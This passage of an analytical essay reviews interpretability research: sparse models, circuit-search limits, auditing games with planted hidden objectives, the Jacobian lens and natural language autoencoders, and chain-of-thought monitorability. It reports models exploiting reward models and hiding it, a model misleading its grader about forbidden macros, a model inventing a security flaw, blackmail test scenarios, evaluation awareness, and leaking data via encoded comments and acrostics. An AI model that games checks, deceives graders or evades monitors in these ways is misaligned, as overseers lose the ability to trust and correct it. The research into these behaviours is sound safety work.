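| Share of sampled nonzero weights that pass | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, a small dense model | 12% | 0.4% |

The stricter test greatly widens the gap between sparse and dense models, so the benefit of sparsity doesn't come from lenient scoring. However, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the most readable model still lack a reliable rule. About 99 percent of that model's weights are zero, so counting them as explained would raise the reported coverage from about 15 percent to over 99 percent.

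### How far the price has fallen

Later work has reduced the compute needed for sparsity by adding it to existing models. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a gate on each attention link between two tokens and trained the model to keep as few gates open as it could without exceeding a set loss. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its links while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44 percent while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. If loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier examples, these increases are equivalent to losing about 11 and 30 percent of the compute. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to 100 times fewer links. This is a good trade-off, but the method simplifies only attention and leaves the neuron layers as dense as before.

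In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each table of weights with the product of two sparse tables. Each value that passes between the two tables becomes a unit with few inputs and outputs. After they replaced all 48 attention and neuron tables in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights, the model had a loss of 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, while their method needed 21 million.

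This cuts the training data by more than 99 percent, but the comparison is between two sparse models, so it doesn't measure how much ability the original model lost. The task was also much easier, because about 32 percent of the weights remained, compared with 0.1 percent in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but in the largest they replaced only one table.

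Limiting activity instead of weights may also take less compute. The readable model built by Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with the same loss. Their fitted formula implies that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. These results come from very small models, so the formula may not hold for large ones.

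A sparse copy can also match a model's outputs without using the same mechanisms. OpenAI's researchers tried to prevent this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and translating activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's feature for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The penalty for sparsity has fallen quickly since November 2025, but nobody has yet made a capable model as readable as OpenAI's small ones, or shown that a sparse copy explains everything its original does.

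### The search is hard in the worst case

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes the search for circuits mathematically. In a simplified case, suppose any one of several neurons is enough to produce the right answer on a given prompt, and we want the smallest group that handles every prompt. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

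NP-hardness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast method can work on every network, but a typical trained network may be much easier. Researchers can also settle for a group of neurons slightly larger than the minimum. In the set-cover example with 1,000 prompts, repeatedly choosing the neuron that handles the most remaining prompts never takes more than about 7.5 times the minimum number. That bound fails when neurons cancel or compensate for one another, as they do in real networks, but approximate methods often work even without it. For example, finding the best pair of sparse tables is also NP-hard, but Yan and colleagues found useful ones.

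Guaranteeing that a dangerous neuron never activates is harder. The neuron described earlier that computes ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1) works as a logical "and", and other neurons can work as "or" and "not". A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle, so that some input activates its last neuron exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is the best-known NP-hard problem. A method that could quickly provide this guarantee for every network where it holds would have to solve all such puzzles quickly.

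Ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks built to resist analysis, but a person could make one. A model could be built to misbehave only when a scrambled version of the prompt matches a stored number. An auditor might read every step of this check and still be unable to find the prompt that triggers it. The labels would still be useful, because the auditor could see the check and remove it. The argument also doesn't rule out guarantees about one network on a limited set of inputs, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

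### Several explanations can fit one network

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can arrive at several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis. This becomes a problem when the explanations make different predictions. Suppose a network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and *s* is their sum. It computes

output = ReLU(*s*) − 2 × ReLU(*s* − 1)

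Researchers test a three-input network with up to two inputs switched on. It outputs 0 when no inputs are on, 1 when one is on, and 0 when two are on. One researcher concludes that the network detects whether exactly one input is on, and another that it detects whether an odd number are on. Both explanations fit every test. With all three inputs on, the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, but the network outputs −1, so both are wrong.

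Something similar happens in trained networks. The February 2026 replication studied sentences in which a pronoun should match the first of two names. In the sentences used to find the circuit, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The replication ran the search 100 times on one model with different random starting points, and 77 runs met the target. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender, although the original model got 81 percent of those cases right. The circuits were small and accurate on the original sentences, but they described a rule the model wasn't relying on.

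Korznikov and colleagues could test learned dictionaries for the same weakness because they knew the true units of their readable model. They found that a dictionary can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly from parts that don't match the true ones. They gave a transcoder the correct number of entries, both in total and active at once. It reproduced the layer with 1 percent error, but the average similarity between a true neuron's output direction and the closest learned one was 0.71. For a sparse autoencoder, the average was 0.47. Rarely active neurons probably account for part of the shortfall, since they barely affect the error but count fully in the average.

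These examples are trained networks, so the result can't be dismissed as a worst case that trained networks might be expected to avoid. But it is less final than NP-hardness, because each new kind of test can eliminate explanations, and some of the remaining ones may describe mechanisms that the network actually duplicates. In a comment on the replication, one researcher suggests removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the components outside a circuit, instead of all of them at once. That makes it harder for a search to succeed by choosing removals whose effects happen to cancel out.

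### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is a common way to define an explanation. Researchers propose an algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as an explanation if changing a variable and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same answer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2026) question whether this is enough.

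Suppose someone claims that a network decides whether two digits add up to more than 9 by first calculating their sum. If the activations differ for each of the 100 pairs of digits, a table with 100 entries can translate every pattern into the correct sum, however the network works. Interventions don't reveal whether the network calculates the sum, because to set the sum to 12, the table can supply the activations for 5 and 7, and the network will answer "yes" because it gets that pair right. A suitable table could support the same claim about almost any other algorithm that gives the right answers.

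This problem affects almost any network whose activations preserve the differences between inputs, whether or not the network has been trained, because the flaw lies in the mapping. Researchers can avoid it by allowing only simple mappings, for instance by requiring the sum to lie along a single direction. A network can then fail the test, so passing it is informative. But the result also depends on how the network stores the sum, so a network that arranges its numbers around a circle might fail even though it does add them.

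Another safeguard is to test whether a method finds an explanation where none should exist. The February replication changed the pronoun task so that the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that chose the right word over 95 percent of the time. A real pronoun task needed only about 10, so circuit size was somewhat informative, but the search could still produce a circuit for a behaviour the model had never learned. Networks with random parameters provide the same kind of test for dictionaries. A claimed breakthrough should include a control of this kind.

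### Which breakthroughs remain possible

The theory does not rule out a sudden improvement in labels, because describing each neuron better or choosing a better unit does not require finding the smallest possible circuit or proving something about every input. Label share could therefore rise quickly while dangerous combinations and rare triggers remained as hard to find as before.

An efficient way to turn a dense model into a sparse one with the same mechanisms would be more useful, because it could also raise trace share. The complexity results don't rule this out, since an approximate conversion would often be good enough. The most convincing demonstration would be for researchers to repeat the bracket experiment on a capable model, using the sparse copy to predict a surprising failure and then observing that failure in the original.

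Neither advance would explain how thousands of small circuits together produce reasoning or planning. Sawant and Krejčí list a theory of this among the things the field still needs. It would be the most important kind of breakthrough, because without it a complete circuit for a complex task could be correct but too long for anyone to understand. However, such a theory may not exist. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

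Forecasters can largely rule out only one breakthrough, a fast, general method that certifies any network as safe on every input, because it would require NP-hard problems to be efficiently solvable. Developers could still obtain narrower guarantees by training networks that are easy to check. The theory does not settle how likely the other advances are in any given year.

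## Evidence from tests of practical use

An interpretability tool can be useful long before anyone knows how much of a network it explains. The practical test is whether people who can look inside a model find more of its problems than people who can only talk to it. Barez and colleagues think it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are good enough for the most important failures. Results since 2025 are mixed, and larger feature dictionaries have contributed little to the successes.

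### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

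Four teams looked for the problem in the model without knowing about its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it seems. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had both the model's weights and its training data, and the data may have mattered more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which AI agents audited the same model. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, which included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other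 text. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models to an AI investigator that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair received stronger training against confessing.

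The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
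| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words a second AI model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the audited model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on those trained on documents, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

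Sparse autoencoders helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. With one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. Its features for AI governance indicated a topic to ask about. But the investigator found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two behavioural tools. A clue from a model's internals helps only if the investigator can turn it into the right hypothesis. For another model, which cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder had features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions.

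Part of the behavioural tools' lead comes from good engineering. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it scored no better than with chat alone. Having a second model supply varied inputs raised the score by about 17 to 23 points. Internal tools might gain as much from similar work, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already added several rounds of filtering to theirs. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might also make better use of the clues.

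The way the behaviours are planted is another source of error. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that crude training damages a model in ways that affect the audit. They took 80 published models that hide a decision rule, such as when to buy a car, and trained new versions with a less damaging method. An investigator using the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, gained more accuracy on models whose general abilities had improved more. In a second collection of 19 models, general knowledge and the success of the logit lens had a correlation of 0.76.

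Benchmarks made from damaged models could therefore understate what internal tools can do on undamaged ones. Benchmarks can also overstate it, because Wang and colleagues found that training on documents left traces in some models' activations that made the planted behaviour unrealistically easy to read.

### Probes, prompts and the case for dictionaries

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared dictionaries with the simplest internal tool, a linear probe, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data. Probes that could use only a few dictionary features generalised worse. Training the dictionary on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the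 team gave dictionary research a lower priority afterwards.

Two advantages of probes explain this result. A probe on the original activations can use all the information in them, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It also learns from labelled examples of the exact property researchers want to detect, while a dictionary divides up the activations without being trained to find any particular property.

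*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to steering, changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. On two Gemma 2 models, asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered better than any internal method. One of the best methods for detecting concepts was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task.

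However, a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only problems that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features without labels. The paper studied helpful models that became malicious on unrelated topics after narrow training, for example on insecure code. Comparing activations before and after this training revealed several "misaligned persona" features, including one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening that feature made a healthy model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

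Researchers could not have trained a probe for this persona without first suspecting that it existed. Once they know about it, a probe may well monitor it better than a dictionary. The negative results are therefore much stronger evidence against using dictionaries to detect known problems than against using them to find unknown ones. But AuditBench also tested dictionaries on unknown problems, and they usually didn't help.

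*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field more broadly. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote AxBench, so he knows the negative results well. He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living cells because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also credits interpretability with practical improvements. The discovery of induction heads, attention units that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a rival type of language model, and close study of how models encode word order helped make long inputs possible.

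These are real benefits, but Potts counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, so his examples are weak evidence of the value of explaining a larger share of a model. He concedes much more on safety: "I still don't have a success story to point to here." His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it through informal analysis, and fixed it with better training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or feature to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later.

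### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn activations directly into words. The first, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, released in July with Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

After the last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that its layers read and update, by a fixed table *W* to get a score for each token it could produce next. The logit lens applies *W* to a middle layer as well, but this works badly in early layers, where the model stores information in a different form. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference:

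- *Measure.* Researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number at the chosen layer would change the last layer's numbers, at the same token and at later ones. The resulting table of effects is called a Jacobian.
- *Average.* They average these tables over many tokens in 1,000 texts, which gives one table *J* for the layer.
- *Read.* They multiply the current activations *h* by *J* and then by *W*, and rank the tokens by score.

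token scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*)

The function "norm" rescales the numbers in the usual way. Averaging is the most important step, because the Jacobian on a single text would mix the concept with how that text happens to use it. The average shows which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

The lens also gives each word a direction at each layer, so researchers can swap one concept for another. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swap the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions (with invented numbers, 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5) and leave everything else unchanged, the model answers "6".

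They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 percent of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the swaps didn't work just because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

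The words in the lens explain at most 10 percent of the variance in activations at any layer, but this part has a disproportionate effect. In one experiment, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken step without the lens and split it into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part, which held about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

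The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also misses much of what the model does automatically. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens, the model said a Spanish passage was in French, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model must also keep track of line length to break lines at the right width, but no numbers appear in the lens while it does this. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

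### Natural language autoencoders

The second method produces whole paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder's counterpart with ordinary English in place of the dictionary. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- *Describe.* The first, called the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
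- *Rebuild.* The second, called the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
- *Compare.* The squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations is the error. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild more accurately.

Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't grade the description directly. Anthropic explains that they treat a description as good if the activation can be accurately rebuilt from it. The copies write nonsense at first, so both start by training on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the rebuilt activations explain about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the originals, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

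Editing the descriptions can also change the model's behaviour. Given the first line of a couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

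A description can identify an activation without explaining it, an objection that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a closely related method that Chalnev developed independently of Anthropic. The method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

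The two models could develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. The verbalizer made false statements, and the reconstructor relied on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own descriptions by paraphrasing, reordering and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information isn't hidden in the exact wording. But this test wouldn't catch a code that uses false content, such as naming the wrong Korean king to indicate the right dynasty, because the wrong name would still be there after translation.

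The descriptions do contain such errors. They often include made-up quotations or names, and this doesn't become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. Removing true claims harms the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. All of these checks concern the text the model was reading, which researchers can look up, but a claim about what the model intends is much harder to check.

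Researchers can test an interpretability method's practical use by checking whether it reveals facts that they know and the model doesn't report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages and compares what the autoencoders' descriptions reveal with the model's answers when it is asked directly in 32 ways. This is the right comparison because a description adds little if a direct question would have produced the same answer.

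### What the tools found before release

Anthropic used these methods in its pre-release audits, which are closer to real use than any game. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented "Russian" internally well before it wrote any, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The auditors therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

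This is probably the clearest practical success so far, because the auditors could independently confirm the cause it led them to. In another case, behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. A rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate circuit analysis supported this. In both cases, the internal tool helped to diagnose a fault that ordinary testing had already found.

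Internal tools have also detected things that the models' outputs didn't reveal. A training task for Claude Mythos Preview forbade the use of macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line of code claiming that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the model meant this line to mislead whatever program graded its work, although it hadn't stated that intention in its output.

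Awareness of being tested matters most here, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only for the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any token's description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its output. In ordinary coding sessions, 4 percent of responses were counted as aware.

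The measure failed on the evaluation where a failure was easiest to notice. In this scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The descriptions mentioned a test less often than Opus 4.6 itself said the situation looked like one. Sampling was part of the reason. If 20 tokens in a 5,000-token response reveal that the model suspects a test, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only about 18 percent of the time. Describing every token is rarely practical, since a 10,000-token transcript would require up to 5 million tokens of descriptions. But sampling wasn't the only problem, because even tokens right next to the model's statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

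The Jacobian lens produced a more worrying result on a similar scenario. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but its responses mentioned that it might be in a test in 71 percent of them. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from its activations. Mentions of a test fell to 3 percent of trials, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 percent. It still refused in most trials, usually on ethical grounds. But the original result of zero had made the model look safer than it was, which the behavioural test alone couldn't have shown.

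Other findings from the lens are harder to assess. In one coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a security flaw and decided to invent one. "Panic" and then "fake" appeared in the lens before it wrote anything about deception. Besides catching cases like this, a monitor would need a low rate of false alarms, and selected cases don't show how often "fake" appears when a model is doing nothing wrong. Single words can also mislead. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output, the lens showed "hiding" before the output had arrived. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private.

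### The 2025 model, audited again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the model that exploits reward models. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that contained none of the invented documents, and gave them to an AI investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the natural language autoencoder, the investigator could find the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

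Both tools had the same investigator and scoring rule, so this is reasonably good evidence that usefulness jumped when researchers changed the method. There is no comparable evidence that it rose smoothly as dictionaries grew. But the result concerns one model, and the natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it began as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. The result also depended on which layer it read, since versions trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

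The step was also smaller than it sounds. The new tool helped the investigator explain the model's odd habits but did not help find significantly more of them. When the investigator could search only the training text that contained the invented documents, a simple search worked well and the new tool added nothing. The AuditBench tools most similar to these autoencoders are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in plain English. They were among the best internal tools in AuditBench, but improved on chat for only eight of the 14 behaviours. Running both of Anthropic's new methods on all 56 AuditBench models would show much more clearly how large the step was.

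### How much coverage a useful tool needs

Tools that capture more of a network's activations have not been more useful in practice. The Jacobian lens captures at most a tenth of the variance in activations, yet it revealed that a safety test was misleading. A probe may read only a single direction and still detect harmful prompts almost perfectly. Large dictionaries reconstruct far more of the activations than either, but have the weakest record in audits. For finding a problem, reading the right part of the network and producing a result that someone can understand seem to matter more than covering most of the network.

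A tool with low coverage can still be good at finding problems. Suppose a fault shows up in 30 conversations, and the tool has an independent 10 percent chance of revealing it in each one. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 96 percent. But if the fault runs entirely through the automatic processing that the tool can't read, the chance is zero, however many conversations are checked. Developers can therefore use partial tools like these to catch more problems by 2030, but to show that a model has no hidden objective, they would have to know what the tools miss, which probably requires high coverage.

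## Evidence on the race with capability growth

A tool that finds problems in one model may miss more of them in its successor. In the outpacing scenario, researchers can explain a shrinking share of the leading model's mechanisms because the number of mechanisms grows faster than they can explain them. Developers publish plenty of evidence that models are becoming more capable, but this is only indirect evidence of how many mechanisms the models contain.

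### What the capability trends measure

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, completes half of those that take 320 minutes. At that rate, task length doubles about every 3.7 months. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling problem, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent. If the full correction applies to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about 4.3 months.

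METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down later in 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, so harder ones can take over when models master the old ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

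*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate all these numbers together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale.

Even a clear trend on this scale can be hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes private benchmarks, and the first Mythos model scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* describes the writer Ramez Naam's objection that Claude models had previously lagged behind OpenAI's, so this was mostly Anthropic catching up. Zvi prefers to compare Claude with Claude, because the weaknesses that held back the older scores should affect Mythos too. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that, after Mythos 5.2, Anthropic decided a change of slope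 fits its scores better than the one-time jump it had reported before.

Neither measure counts mechanisms. Two networks that give identical answers receive the same *θ*, even if one contains ten times as many mechanisms as the other. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block exploit generation, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A cybersecurity benchmark would therefore rank them differently even though the network is the same. A model may also complete longer tasks without getting larger, because it has more time to reason or better software around it.

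Suppose the number of mechanisms grows as the task horizon raised to some power *e*, and the horizon doubles every four months, so it grows eightfold in a year.

| Value of *e* (illustration) | Yearly growth in mechanisms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times |

If researchers doubled the number of explained mechanisms every year, they would gain ground in the first two rows and lose ground in the other two. Nobody knows the value of *e*, so a more precise estimate of the horizon would do little to settle the question. OpenAI's finding that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries is more direct evidence that the total number of mechanisms grows, but it doesn't give a yearly rate.

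### How turnover ages a map

Even if networks stopped getting more complicated, researchers would have to keep up with new ones. Anthropic made four releases in 108 days. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

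If a team needs six months to map a model in detail and the developer replaces the model every ten weeks, the finished map describes a model two or three versions old.

How much this matters depends on how many explanations survive each replacement. Suppose a share *r* of them still holds for the next version, and researchers explain another *g* percentage points of the network before the version after that. Coverage then settles at

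*g* / (1 − *r*)

With *g* at 5 points, coverage settles at 10 percent if half the explanations survive and at 25 percent if 80 percent do. If 95 percent survive, it could eventually reach 100 percent. Turnover can therefore make coverage level off just as diminishing returns would, even when researchers are working as fast as ever and the remaining parts are no harder to explain. Further training of the same network should preserve more explanations than training a new one from scratch, but developers rarely disclose which they have done.

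A tool that researchers can rerun on every model loses less value than a map. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave an AI investigator interpretability tools and had it review each test transcript. A second model then scored, from 1 to 10, how strongly the internal evidence connected awareness of being tested to something the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher:

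| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 43% |

This is encouraging for interpretability, because Anthropic could produce the measure for a new model by the time of its release, but it is less encouraging about the models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which supports the latest rise. However, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge model may also report a connection where none exists, so the test's 43 percent could be some way from the true share.

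### When models write down less of their reasoning

Without using interpretability, developers can learn a lot about a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, researchers have to explain more of the network to keep the same level of oversight.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures monitorability, or how far a model's problems can be detected by reading its outputs and written reasoning. Astra performs a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. OpenAI tests the monitor with access to only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. It scores the monitor by g-mean², the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent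 and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

On average, Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and more often almost none. On several tests the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length, so developers may be able to recover some monitorability by making Astra reason longer. On the two tests where the gap didn't close, a change in the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change.

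Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to monitor than Sol's. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra more often acknowledged the hint in its final answers. But part of the difference arose because Astra was worse at hiding leaks. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata.

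OpenAI also tested whether Astra can control what it writes while it thinks. It gave models exam questions along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

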